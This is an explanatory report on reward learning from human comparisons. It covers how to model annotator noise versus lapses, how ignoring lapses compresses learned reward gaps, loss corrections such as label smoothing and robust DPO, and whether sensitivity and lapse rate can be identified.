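# Estimating annotator noise and lapses while actively querying preferences

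## What is the difference between a noisy answer and a lapse?

Reward learning from human comparisons trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. A person, called an *annotator*, looks at two options, such as two chatbot replies or two clips of a simulated robot, and picks the better one. Each comparison is a *query*. A learning algorithm then fits a reward function, which gives every option a number, so that the options people picked tend to get the higher numbers. Further training pushes the system towards behaviour with high reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the method to teach simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Contractors compared clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds on average to answer each query. Much the same procedure is now used to train language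 models, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes it as the standard two-stage framework for aligning them.

Collecting answers takes time and money, so many learners choose their queries instead of drawing them at random, a practice called active querying. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) describes a typical algorithm, which keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions. After each answer, the algorithm raises the probability of the functions under which that answer was likely and lowers the probability of the others. The updated distribution is the *posterior*, the distribution over the unknowns given the answers so far. The best next query is the one whose answer should reduce the remaining uncertainty the most.

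All of this depends on the probability that an annotator would give a particular answer if a given reward function were true. People do not always pick the option they value more, so the learner needs a model of their errors.

### Noise fades as the gap grows, and lapses do not

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write Δ for the *reward gap*, the reward of option A minus the reward of option B. The model gives

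P(A over B) = σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The log-odds of choosing A are therefore βΔ. The annotator's *sensitivity*, β, sets how steeply the chance of choosing the better option rises with the gap. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) call β a rationality constant in *B-Pref*, a benchmark with simulated annotators. As β goes to infinity, the chance of picking the better option approaches 1, and at β = 0 every answer is random.

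Errors in this model come from limited ability to tell close options apart. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) notes that they are common when the two options are nearly equal, and they become vanishingly rare as the gap grows. The second property seems implausible for real people. Someone who has looked away from the screen, or who is clicking through the job for the money, will get an obvious comparison wrong about as often as a subtle one. Christiano and colleagues therefore added to the formula a 10% chance that the annotator answers uniformly at random, reasoning that human raters have a constant probability of error that does not decay to zero even when the reward difference is extreme.

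With ℓ for the *lapse rate*, the share of queries that the annotator answers by a coin flip, the model becomes

P(A over B) = ℓ/2 + (1 − ℓ)σ(βΔ).

The annotator lapses on a fraction ℓ of queries, ignoring the options and choosing A half the time. On the rest, the annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model. The table gives the chance that each of three annotators picks the better option. The first is sensitive and never lapses, the second is equally sensitive but lapses on a tenth of queries, and the third never lapses but is half as sensitive.

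| Reward gap Δ | β = 1, ℓ = 0 | β = 1, ℓ = 0.1 | β = 0.5, ℓ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (small) | 62.2% | 61.0% | 56.2% |
| 2 (medium) | 88.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% |
| 6 (large) | 99.8% | 94.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 (very large) | over 99.9% | 95.0% | 99.3% |

At the small gap, lapses lower accuracy by only about one percentage point, and about one in eight of the lapsing annotator's wrong answers comes from a coin flip. At a gap of 6, noise alone would produce one wrong answer in about 400, but the lapsing annotator produces one in 19, and roughly 96% of those errors are coin flips. Increasing the gap further barely helps this annotator, whose accuracy cannot exceed 95%.

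The last column is there because low sensitivity can pass for lapsing. At a gap of 6 the second and third annotators are nearly indistinguishable, although they differ clearly at 2 and again at 10. For this reason *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, which analysed judgements about the rate of flashes and beeps, counts as lapses only the errors that remain at the asymptote of the curve, and not every error on the easiest stimuli in the experiment. An *easy query* is accordingly one whose gap is so large that an attentive annotator would almost never err, and how large that is depends on β. (Even errors at the asymptote can have causes other than inattention.)

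An overall error rate is even less useful than accuracy at one gap for telling noise from lapses. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) simulated annotators by drawing β from between 0.1 and 10 and a separate probability of accidental error from between 0 and 0.2. Most of these annotators were wrong on 15–40% of queries, close to the 12–37% that an earlier study measured in people. Many mixtures of noise and lapses would produce error rates in that range.

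In one careful test on human data, adding a lapse term did not improve predictions. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, added a constant chance of a random answer to three choice models and fitted its size to 1,812 human preferences about a simulated delivery task. For all three models, the error in predicting held-out answers was the same to three decimal places with and without the term. But they had already filtered their annotators heavily. Of 143 people, they dropped 58 for poor scores on a comprehension survey and another 35 for ever preferring to drive the vehicle into a sheep. The sheep question is an easy query, so the filter would have removed many of the people who lapse before the models were fitted. The result is decent evidence that a lapse term adds little after strict screening, but it provides little evidence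 about unscreened answers.

### The psychometric function

Psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli, has dealt with both kinds of error for a long time. Its central object is the *psychometric function*, the curve that relates the strength of a stimulus to the probability of a response. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, write it in the general form

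ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x).

Here x is the stimulus strength, such as the contrast of a faint pattern, and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The threshold α sets F's position along the x-axis, and the slope β sets how steeply it rises. The other two parameters compress the curve vertically. The lower bound γ is the rate of positive or correct responses when there is no signal, and the upper bound is 1 − λ, so λ is how far performance falls short of perfect when the stimulus is arbitrarily strong.

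The choice model with lapses is a psychometric function. When the chance of choosing A is plotted against the signed gap Δ, the function's parameters are γ = λ = ℓ/2, with F = σ(βΔ). *Sensory cue-combination in the context of newly learned categories* used a curve of this kind for people sorting stimuli into two invented categories, and described it as a mixture of a discrimination process and a random guessing process.

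Many psychophysics papers instead plot the proportion of *correct* answers against the size of the gap. With two options, the curve starts at γ = 0.5, because someone who can see no difference is still right half the time. Setting F = 2σ(βΔ) − 1 for positive gaps gives the same probabilities. A guess rate of 0.5 in such a paper comes from having two options and does not mean that the observer was inattentive on half the trials.

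### Two meanings of "lapse rate"

In the literature, "lapse rate" can mean either ℓ, the share of trials on which the person guesses, or λ, the error rate that remains on even the easiest trials. A random guess between two options is right half the time, so λ = ℓ/2. In this report, *lapse rate* always means ℓ, and *lapse shortfall* means λ.

In psychophysics papers, "lapse rate" mostly means λ. *ASTEROID*, a clinical test of stereo vision, defines it as the probability of a wrong answer when the stimulus is well above threshold. That test offers four options, so a random answer is wrong three times in four, and λ would be 3ℓ/4 instead of the ℓ/2 that holds for pairs. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* uses ℓ, treating lapse trials as 50% correct. *Psychophysical measurements in children* (Witton, Talcott and Henning, 2017) also uses ℓ for its simulated observers, but the 19% it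 quotes for real children is λ, the share of easy catch trials they got wrong. If all those errors came from coin-flip guesses, the children were guessing on 38% of trials.

Work on reward learning has the same ambiguity under other names. Lee and colleagues simulate mistakes by *reversing* the annotator's answer with probability ε. The chance of choosing A is then (1 − ε)σ(βΔ) + ε(1 − σ(βΔ)), which simplifies to ε + (2 × (1/2 − ε))σ(βΔ), the lapse model with ℓ = 2ε. An annotator who presses the wrong key on 10% of queries and one who guesses on 20% produce statistically identical answers. Here are the figures from both fields on one footing:

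| Source | Figure as published | ℓ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, assumed for annotators | 10% random answers | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Lee and colleagues, simulated "Mistake" annotator | 10% reversed answers | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Wichmann and Hill, upper limit allowed in fitting | λ = 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Witton and colleagues, children | 19% of catch trials wrong | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The two "10%" assumptions in reward learning differ. Wichmann and Hill take a genuine shortfall above 0.06 as a sign that the observer needs encouragement or replacement. Christiano and colleagues assume annotators who would narrowly meet that standard.

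Another source of confusion is that some researchers put all of an annotator's unreliability into a single number, and disagree about which number. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives two options for an annotator's level of commitment θ. It can be the chance of answering attentively instead of at random, which is 1 − ℓ, or a multiplier on the reward gap inside the Bradley–Terry formula, which is β. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a similar pair: a probability of reporting the label the model favours, and a multiplier on the gap. Either of these can also represent someone who systematically reverses their answers, which random answering cannot. The two options agree when an annotator is perfectly diligent or answers purely by chance. In between, they make different predictions about easy queries, as the second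 and third annotators in the first table show, and there seems to be no good reason to assume that real annotators fail in only one of the two ways.

### From stimuli to rewards

The psychologist Louis Thurstone applied psychophysics to preferences almost a century ago. He writes in *The Measurement of Value* that he was teaching the classical methods at the University of Chicago and found it dull to ask students which of two weights was heavier. He asked them instead which of two offences was more serious, or which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, and then looked for a theory that would fit the proportion of students who chose each answer.

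The correspondence is easiest to see when an experimenter can vary a quantity in one option. Suppose option A contains x dollars and has reward wx, while option B has a fixed reward r. The annotator chooses A with probability ℓ/2 + (1 − ℓ)σ(β(wx − r)). This curve crosses 50% at x = r/w, where the two options are worth the same. This point of indifference corresponds to the threshold and depends only on the reward function. Changing β tilts the curve around that point, and changing ℓ flattens it towards 50%. The slope there is (1 − ℓ)βw/4, so it measures the sensitivity β once the lapse rate ℓ and the reward scale w are known.

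Experiments on economic choice work this way. *Studying neural responses for multi-component economic choices in human and non-human primates* describes a protocol in which one option stays fixed while the amount of a reward in the other varies. A sigmoid fitted to the choices gives the amount at which the subject picks each option half the time. *Temporal Discounting and Search Habits* fits a similar curve to differences in payoff, and interprets its slope as sensitivity and its midpoint as the difference at which a person is indifferent.

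In a two-option detection task, "threshold" often means the stimulus level at which 75% of answers are correct. The equivalent in a preference task without lapses is a gap of about 1.1/β, so this kind of threshold is another measure of sensitivity and is unrelated to indifference.

The analogy has a more serious limit. A psychophysicist sets the stimulus strength and so knows it. Nobody sets the reward gap between two chatbot replies or knows it in advance, because the reward is what the queries are meant to estimate. Thurstone stated explicitly that his stimuli had no ordinary physical dimension and that his unit of measurement was subjective. A preference learner therefore has to infer where each query falls on the horizontal axis from the same answers that reveal the shape of the curve. It cannot turn up the contrast to get an easy trial. It can only ask about a pair whose *estimated*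 rewards are far apart, and a "wrong" answer may mean that the estimate is wrong.

### Why a learner wants each quantity

The goal is normally to estimate the reward function. Sensitivity, β, matters because it determines what reward gap a given proportion of answers implies. If 73% of an attentive annotator's answers favour A, the gap is 1 when β = 1 and 2 when β = 0.5.

The lapse rate limits how much the learner should conclude from one answer. For example, two candidate reward functions might start out equally probable, one putting A ahead by 6 and the other putting B ahead by 6, with β = 1. If the annotator picks A and the learner assumes no lapses, the odds move to about 400 to 1 in favour of the first candidate. With ℓ = 0.1 they move to 18 to 1, and even a much larger gap could not take them past 19 to 1, which is (1 − ℓ/2) divided by ℓ/2. A learner that wrongly assumes ℓ = 0 will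 overreact to a single careless click, and a curve fitted under that assumption will usually have too shallow a slope.

Statisticians call such an unknown a *nuisance parameter*, meaning that the model must include it to get something else right, but it is not itself the target. Wichmann and Hill treat γ and λ this way. They consider it important to get the values right, but of secondary scientific interest. Whether a parameter counts as a nuisance depends on the purpose, however. Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method*, a demonstration from a psychophysics software package, lets the user declare each of the four parameters to be of primary interest, a nuisance or fixed. Someone buying annotations may well want to declare β and ℓ to be of primary interest, because they describe the annotator and not the options.

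Noise and lapses may also respond to the same remedy. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) models a person who attends only as far as it is worth the effort, and fits psychometric functions to choices simulated from that model at four levels of incentive. As the stakes rose, the estimated shortfall at each end of the curve fell from about 0.21 to 0.01 and the curve became steeper, while the threshold hardly moved. These are theoretical predictions, not measurements of people. If annotators behave this way, better pay would reduce both noise and lapses without shifting the point of indifference, which is the part of the curve that represents the preference.

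## What happens to the learned reward if lapses are ignored?

A model without a lapse term has to treat every wrong answer as noise. Noise almost never causes an error on an easy query, where the reward gap is large, so the model can fit such an error only by lowering the sensitivity, β. The lower β also applies to queries with small gaps, where the annotator was answering normally, so the whole choice curve comes out too shallow.

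The effect comes from the log-likelihood, which a maximum-likelihood fit makes as large as possible. For a psychometric function ψ it is

Σ [cᵢ ln ψ(xᵢ) + wᵢ ln(1 − ψ(xᵢ))],

where cᵢ and wᵢ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers at stimulus strength xᵢ. As ψ approaches 1, ln(1 − ψ) heads towards minus infinity. With no wrong answers at that strength, wᵢ is zero and the term disappears. One wrong answer brings it back, and a curve that put the chance of an error near zero suddenly fits very badly.

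### One lapse in 300 trials

Wichmann and Hill illustrate this with six blocks of 50 trials in a visual detection task with two options. Before the last trial, the observer has made no errors at the strongest stimulus, and the best-fitting curve has a slope of 1.045 at its threshold. On the last trial the observer blinks and guesses wrong, which lowers accuracy in that block from 100% to 98%. With λ (the lapse shortfall) fixed at zero, this one trial out of 300 nearly halves the slope of the best fit, to 0.560.

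The curve flattens because the first curve's parameters put the chance of an error at the strongest stimulus at about one in 300 trillion. Flattening the curve worsens its fit to the other five blocks, but this lowers the likelihood much less than keeping such a tiny error probability would. When Wichmann and Hill let λ vary as well, they get λ = 0.014 and a slope of 1.062, almost the same as before the blink.

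They acknowledge that the example may look exaggerated because the last stimulus is much stronger than the others, so they ran simulations to measure the bias in more ordinary experiments.

### More data does not remove the bias

The simulated observers all had the same underlying curve. Wichmann and Hill varied four things:

- the placement of the six stimulus strengths (seven schemes, some clustered near the threshold, some spread out and some skewed towards easy or hard trials);
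- the true λ (six values from 0 to 0.05, which means ℓ from 0 to 0.1 for observers who guess);
- the total number of trials (120, 240, 480 or 960);
- the fitting method (λ fixed at zero, or free to vary between 0 and 0.06).

That makes 336 combinations. With 2,000 repeats of each, they fitted 672,000 data sets containing about 300 million simulated trials.

With λ fixed at zero, the fits underestimated the slope by up to 30% and misplaced the threshold by up to about 8% of the stimulus range. Errors were largest in schemes with at least one very easy stimulus, as the log-likelihood would suggest. Leaving out easy stimuli does little to fix this. An experimenter does not know in advance which stimuli will be easy, and leaving them out makes the slope estimate less precise, because answers at high performance levels carry a lot of information about the curve. Even a scheme with every stimulus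 below 80% correct gave significantly biased thresholds.

Collecting more trials makes the problem worse in one respect, because the bias stays about the same size while the estimates cluster more tightly around the wrong value. Wichmann and Hill use the rule of thumb that a good estimator's bias should be less than a quarter of its standard deviation. At 960 trials, the bias of fits with λ = 0 exceeded this limit for both threshold and slope, under every scheme and at virtually every non-zero lapse rate. The true value often lay outside the 95% confidence interval. An experimenter comparing two conditions could easily report a difference in sensitivity when the observer had only lapsed more often in one of them.

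Letting the lapse rate λ vary made the estimates essentially unbiased from 480 trials upwards, although the psychophysicist Nicolaas Prins later failed to replicate this result. At 120 trials, fits with a free λ slightly overestimated the slope, and for observers who rarely lapsed they were no better than fits with λ = 0. They were also somewhat less precise under the schemes with very easy stimuli. The fitted λ was a poor estimate of the observer's actual lapse rate, because lapses are rare and only those on easy trials can be detected. That is acceptable when λ is only a nuisance parameter, but not when it is used to judge an annotator.

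A compromise would be to fix λ at some small value above zero. Wichmann and Hill tried values from 0.01 to 0.05 in further simulations and found that this shifted the bias but did not remove it. The estimates were good when the true λ was within about 0.01 of the assumed one, and otherwise were biased in one direction or the other. They consider this margin too narrow to be useful. Wichmann's fits gave λ values from 0 to 0.05 even for a single observer.

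The tolerance for error in the lapse rate ℓ is about two percentage points either way. If the same tolerance applied to preferences, a reward learner that assumed 10% random answers would do well with annotators who guess on 8–12% of queries and would be biased for all others.

### Large reward gaps shrink the most

An annotator with β = 2 and ℓ = 0.1 shows the same effect in preferences. The table gives the long-run share of answers that favour the better option, the log-odds of that share, and the β that a model without lapses would infer by dividing those log-odds by the true gap.

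| Reward gap Δ | True log-odds βΔ | Better option chosen | Apparent log-odds | Inferred β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 70.8% | 0.89 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 2 | 84.3% | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 4 | 93.4% | 2.65 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 6 | 94.8% | 2.90 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 10 | 95.0% | 2.94 | 0.59 |

The annotator never changes, but the inferred β falls by two thirds as the queries get easier. This is a problem for an active learner, which chooses its queries as it goes. If it moved from easy queries to hard ones, the annotator would seem to become more sensitive. With equal numbers of queries at gaps of 0.5 and 3, the fitted β is about 1.07, much nearer to the estimate from the easy queries, so mixing the two does not average out the problem. The nominal 95% interval would just about reach the true value of 2 after 20 such queries, but after 200 its upper end would be only roughly 1.4.

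All of that assumes the learner knows the gaps, but normally it has to estimate them from the same answers, so the column of apparent log-odds matters more. A reward model has no natural unit, so designers usually set β to 1 and let the model learn gaps directly in log-odds. Without a lapse term, the learned gaps can never exceed ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.94, however many answers the annotator gives. True gaps of 3 and 5 become 2.90 and 2.94, which no realistic amount of data would separate. The tenfold difference between the first and last rows shrinks to 3.3-fold.

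Ignoring lapses preserves the order of the options, because a larger true gap always gives larger apparent log-odds, but it distorts trade-offs. Suppose a clumsy sentence makes a chatbot's reply worse by 1, and a dangerous medical dose makes it worse by 5. If the learner compares each kind of flawed reply with a good one, it will learn penalties of 1.68 and 2.94. Suppose also that a change to the chatbot removes a clumsy sentence from every reply but puts a dangerous dose into some of them. The change is worthwhile under the annotator's real preferences only if fewer than 20% of replies get a dangerous dose, but under the learned reward that threshold rises to 57%.

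This example is close to a worst case, because the learner never compares the two flawed replies with each other. A real reward model has to fit many overlapping comparisons, and the reward gap between the best and worst replies must equal the sum of the gaps between neighbours. For example, suppose three replies have true log-odds of 3 between neighbours and 6 between the best and the worst, and each pair receives equally many answers. With ℓ = 0.1, the apparent log-odds are 2.28 for neighbours and 2.90 for the extremes. No three rewards can reproduce both figures, since 2.28 + 2.28 is not 2.90. The best fit gives 1.95 and 3.89. The fitted model predicts that the annotator will get 98.0% of the easy comparisons right, when the real figure is 94.8%, and 87.5% of the harder ones, when the real figure is 90.7%. A developer could check held-out data for this combination of too much confidence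 on easy pairs and too little on hard ones.

Both gaps in this second example shrink by about 35%, so their relative sizes are still right. Whether the change in scale matters depends on how the developer uses the reward. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, rescaled their learned reward to a fixed standard deviation, which would remove a uniform shrinkage. Language-model training usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, as Liu and colleagues describe in their survey. With that penalty, a reward 35% too small has the same effect as a penalty weight about 1.5 times its intended value.

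### How hard one wrong answer pulls

Developers train neural reward models in small steps to reduce a number called the *loss*, usually the negative log-likelihood of the answers. The gradient of the loss determines how strongly each answer pulls the model's reward gap towards the option the annotator picked. Let z be the model's current log-odds in favour of that option. If the model has βΔ = 6 and the annotator picks the worse option, then z = −6.

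The plain Bradley–Terry loss is −ln σ(z), and its pull is 1 − σ(z). At z = −6 this is 0.998, very nearly the maximum of 1. The loss with lapses replaces σ(z) by the mixture from the choice model:

−ln(ℓ/2 + (1 − ℓ)σ(z)).

In a model that includes lapses, an answer's pull on the learned reward equals its pull in the model without lapses multiplied by the probability, given the answer, that the annotator was attending. For a wrong answer at a scaled reward difference of βΔ = 6 and a lapse rate of ℓ = 0.1, that probability is about 4%, so the pull drops to 0.04.

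A common alternative is label smoothing. Instead of treating the chosen option as certainly better, the learner treats it as better with probability 1 − ε, and the loss becomes

−(1 − ε) ln σ(z) − ε ln σ(−z).

Smoothing resembles a lapse model. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) starts from annotators whose answers are reversed with probability ε, which is the lapse model with ε = ℓ/2. By Jensen's inequality, the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the mixture loss, so smoothing approximates the lapse model. The approximation is poor for our purposes because smoothing only subtracts ε from the plain pull, and a wrong answer at βΔ = 6 still has a pull of 0.95.

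Chowdhury and his co-authors propose a third correction. With L(z) for the plain loss, theirs is

[(1 − ε)L(z) − εL(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

This equals the plain loss on the unreversed answers when averaged over random reversals. The table compares all four, with ℓ = 0.1 or the equivalent ε = 0.05. A negative number means the answer moves the gap *away* from the option the annotator picked.

| Loss | Wrong answer, βΔ = 2 | Wrong answer, βΔ = 6 | Wrong answer, βΔ = 10 | Right answer, βΔ = 6 |
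|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.002 |
| Lapse mixture | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.048 |
| Unbiased correction | 0.94 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 0.058 |

The last column shows that label smoothing shrinks large gaps even when the annotator is right. It would cap them at ln 19 for an annotator who never erred. If the annotator also lapses on a tenth of queries, the cap falls to about 2.25, so smoothing adds to the compression that lapses already cause. Smoothing can still help stop a network from memorising individual labels and pushing their gaps towards infinity.

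The unbiased correction has a larger gradient on wrong answers than the plain loss does, but it also keeps a substantial gradient on right answers long after the plain loss's gradient is close to zero. When 94.8% of answers are right and 5.2% are wrong, the two effects cancel at βΔ = 6, the true value. This requires averaging over many similar answers. On a pair with a single answer, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap widens. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their analysis by assuming bounded parameters.

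With the right ε and enough answers, the mixture loss has its minimum at the true gap, which is what a developer needs. The objection that it is a biased estimate of the plain loss on clean data therefore seems weak. The experiments in the paper that raises this objection do not settle the matter, because they compare the paper's correction with the plain loss and label smoothing but not with the mixture loss.

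A better objection to the mixture is that it treats careless clicks and the model's own mistakes alike. Early in training, a reward model may be confidently wrong about some kind of reply. The annotator's correct answers then have z = −6 and a gradient with respect to z of magnitude 0.04, so the model corrects its mistake more than 20 times as slowly as under the plain loss. Starting with small reward gaps, or adding the lapse term only after some training, would presumably reduce the risk.

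### Do the corrections work?

Most recent work on wrong labels concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Changes in the language model's log-probabilities serve as rewards. The loss has the same form, so the same corrections apply.

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested their correction on a task with a known reward, writing positive film reviews. They reversed 40% of 10,000 training labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, plain DPO reached a mean reward of 0.88, DPO with label smoothing 0.83, and DPO with their correction 0.99, the same as plain DPO on clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model instead, the mean reward was 0.78 with neither adjustment, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with their correction. Smoothing therefore lowered the reward under DPO but raised it with a separate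 reward model. However, reversing 40% of labels corresponds to an annotator who guesses on 80% of queries, so this was a stress test, and we can infer little from it about ordinary lapses.

They also used real human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, whose error rate is unknown. Of the four values of ε they tried, the smallest, 0.1, worked best. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, their correction improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, against 46% for plain DPO and 39% for smoothing. The ranking was the same for a smaller model. The gain over plain DPO is encouraging, but the comparison with smoothing may be unfair because they tuned ε for their own method and reused that value for smoothing.

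Under their theory, a learner that knows the rate still needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as it would with clean answers. In terms of the lapse rate ℓ, this factor is 1/(1 − ℓ)², or 23% more data for ℓ = 0.1.

Other methods have an effect closer to that of the lapse mixture. *ROPO* (2024) notes that DPO gives the most weight to the answers that disagree most with the model, which may amplify label errors, and proposes a more conservative weight when the disagreement is extreme. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate probability of reversal for each comparison. An answer with a probability of 0.5 has no influence, and above 0.5 the model learns the opposite of what the annotator said. A model that treats lapses as coin flips would never reverse an answer this way, because a coin flip is never evidence against the chosen option. Reversing answers also gives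 the learner considerable power to overrule people.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) instead uses loss functions for which the losses on an answer and its reverse always sum to a constant. Random reversals then rescale the average loss without moving its minimum, so the learner does not need to know ε. But minimizing such a loss typically recovers only which option is better. It leaves out how much better that option is, which lapses distort and which the learner needs in tasks where trade-offs matter.

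### From 10% random answers to no lapse term

Reward learning had a lapse term early on. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, for every contractor and task, and built this into the predicted probabilities, which makes their loss a mixture loss. They list the lapse term among several modifications they had found helpful in early experiments. They also report what happened when they removed other parts of the system, such as the choice of queries or the regularisation, but they did not remove the lapse term. Removing it would have shown little, because those experiments used simulated answers without errors.

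Ibarz and colleagues studied label errors more directly in Atari games. They estimated that annotators mislabelled 5–10% of the time, and found that errors at this rate did little harm in most games but serious harm in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where learning from human preferences failed while learning from simulated ones succeeded. Label errors explain only part of this failure, because the annotators also penalised the character's death, which does not lower the game's score.

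Lee and colleagues then made errors a standard part of testing with the simulated annotators of B-Pref. One of them, "Stoc", has β = 1 and never lapses. Another, "Mistake", reverses 10% of its answers and otherwise makes no errors. Two leading algorithms of the time, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, did fairly well with annotators who gave only correct labels but often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake. Each of the benchmark's standard annotators has at most one flaw, so an algorithm never has to separate noise from lapses in the same annotator's answers. Later work, including *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from unreliable preferences, has reused these annotators.

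Lee and colleagues also tried to remedy this by replacing each label y with 0.9y + 0.05, citing Christiano and colleagues as a precedent, but found only marginal gains with the Mistake annotator on a simulated walking task. This is label smoothing, whereas Christiano and colleagues describe a change to the model's predictions. Both methods use 0.9 and 0.05, but at βΔ = 6 the pull of a wrong answer is 0.95 with label smoothing and 0.04 with the changed predictions. The smoothing also matched an annotator who reverses 5% of answers, while the Mistake annotator reverses 10%. The marginal gains are therefore not evidence against a lapse term.

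Current descriptions of reward-model training mostly leave out lapses. The 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues presents plain Bradley–Terry as the standard likelihood, and where it lets annotators differ in reliability, it does so through β. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the Bradley–Terry objective the most common one, but warns that preference labels are judgements made under time pressure, not ground truth. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and recommends treating the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a more complex process. Neither caveat changes the loss in the standard recipe.

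Researchers concerned about unreliable data often deal with it outside the choice model. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data as noisy and often based on the judgements of language models. It keeps the plain loss and gives training examples different weights. Weighting can partly replace a lapse term, because the mixture loss also gives suspicious answers less weight. But an example's weight stays the same whatever the annotator answered, while the mixture loss reduces the influence only of answers that look wrong.

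The word "noise" also refers to very different things in this literature. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tests whether its results survive noisy preferences by drawing labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of 300,000 labels differ from the noiseless ones. The main trend persists, but this doesn't show robustness to lapses, because the test contains none. The errors fall mostly on close comparisons, where the plain loss already accounts for them.

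The same distinction matters when choosing ε, which should be the error rate that remains on the easiest comparisons, not the overall share of labels that look wrong. Using the 0.336 from that experiment as ε would correct for ordinary noise twice. A pair on which 73% of answers agreed would get a corrected share of 120%, and the learner would push its reward gap towards infinity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends values between 0.05 and 0.2 as covering most real annotation noise. Those values correspond to lapse rates from 10% to 40%, a very wide range for a parameter that Wichmann and Hill found they had to get right to within 0.01.

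*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains reward models on graded preferences, replaced half of the training labels with arbitrary ones. The average score on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell only from 0.843 to 0.757. This suggests that lapses at realistic rates do little harm to a reward model's ability to pick the better of two replies, which is all that RewardBench scores. Random answers leave the order of the options intact, so a reward model could do well on such a test and still treat a dangerous reply as only slightly worse than a clumsy one.

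## Can reward, sensitivity and lapse rate be told apart from the same answers?

Correcting for lapses requires a value for the lapse rate, ℓ, which often has to be estimated from the same answers as the reward and the annotator's sensitivity, β. An unknown is *identifiable* if enough data would eventually pin it down. If two settings of the unknowns give every answer the same probability, no amount of data can distinguish them. For this reason, β can't be separated from the scale of the reward in any Bradley–Terry model. β can be separated from ℓ in principle, but this can take an impractically large number of answers if all the queries are hard. If β can change freely from one query to the next, even the relative sizes of the reward gaps aren't identifiable.

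### Sensitivity and the scale of the reward

Doubling every reward and halving β leaves βΔ unchanged, so the probability of every answer stays the same. Xing (2026) gives the general result as a corollary in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*: if β is the same for every pair and nothing else biases the choices, the true rewards multiplied by β reproduce the choice probabilities exactly. A developer therefore has to fix the scale by convention, either by setting β to 1 or by setting the gap between two reference replies to 1 and estimating β in those units. The lapse rate needs no convention because it is a share of queries, which doesn't depend on the reward scale.

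With several annotators, the same convention must apply to all of them, which makes the *ratios* of their sensitivities identifiable. Suppose two annotators who never lapse share the same reward function and judge the same pair of replies many times. One picks A 73% of the time and the other 88%. Their log-odds are about 1 and 2, so the second annotator is twice as sensitive, whatever the reward gap between the replies. If they had judged different pairs, we couldn't draw this conclusion from the same percentages, because the second pair might have a reward gap twice as wide. Annotators therefore need some queries in common, or at least queries connected through shared replies.

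An annotator who cares twice as much about everything gives the same answers as one who discriminates twice as well, so the explanation for a difference between annotators depends heavily on whether we assume they share a reward. Fitting a common reward puts the whole difference into β, while fitting each annotator separately with β = 1 puts it into the scale of the learned rewards. Averaging those separate rewards would then give the more sensitive annotator more influence.

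Comparing two annotators gives a partial check on the assumption. If they differ only in sensitivity, the ratio of their log-odds should be the same on every pair of replies. The ratio will vary if one has a taste the other lacks, for example for concise answers. One annotator's comparisons are not enough to detect such a taste. Xing shows that if the taste adds a fixed amount bᵢ to the appeal of each reply i, rewards of the form βRᵢ + bᵢ fit perfectly, even though careful deliberation would produce different rewards.

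### Hard queries barely distinguish noise from lapses

When the gap is small, σ(βΔ) is close to 1/2 + βΔ/4, and the choice model with lapses becomes

P(A over B) ≈ 1/2 + (1 − ℓ)βΔ/4.

When the reward gap Δ is small, the choice probability depends on β and ℓ only through the product (1 − ℓ)β, so an annotator who sometimes lapses looks like a slightly less sensitive one who never does. When the gap is very large, σ(βΔ) is close to 1 and the probability is about 1 − ℓ/2, which depends on ℓ alone. In between, the curvature of the choice curve helps separate β from ℓ, but only a little until the queries become fairly easy.

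The table compares an annotator with β = 1 and no lapses to one with β = 1.13 and ℓ = 0.1. The last column gives roughly how many answers at that gap are needed, on average, to favour the second annotator by 20 to 1 when that annotator is answering.

| Reward gap Δ | β = 1, ℓ = 0 | β = 1.13, ℓ = 0.1 | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 62.4% | 730,000 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.0% | 1,800,000 |
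| 2 | 88.1% | 86.5% | 2,600 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 94.9% | 28 |

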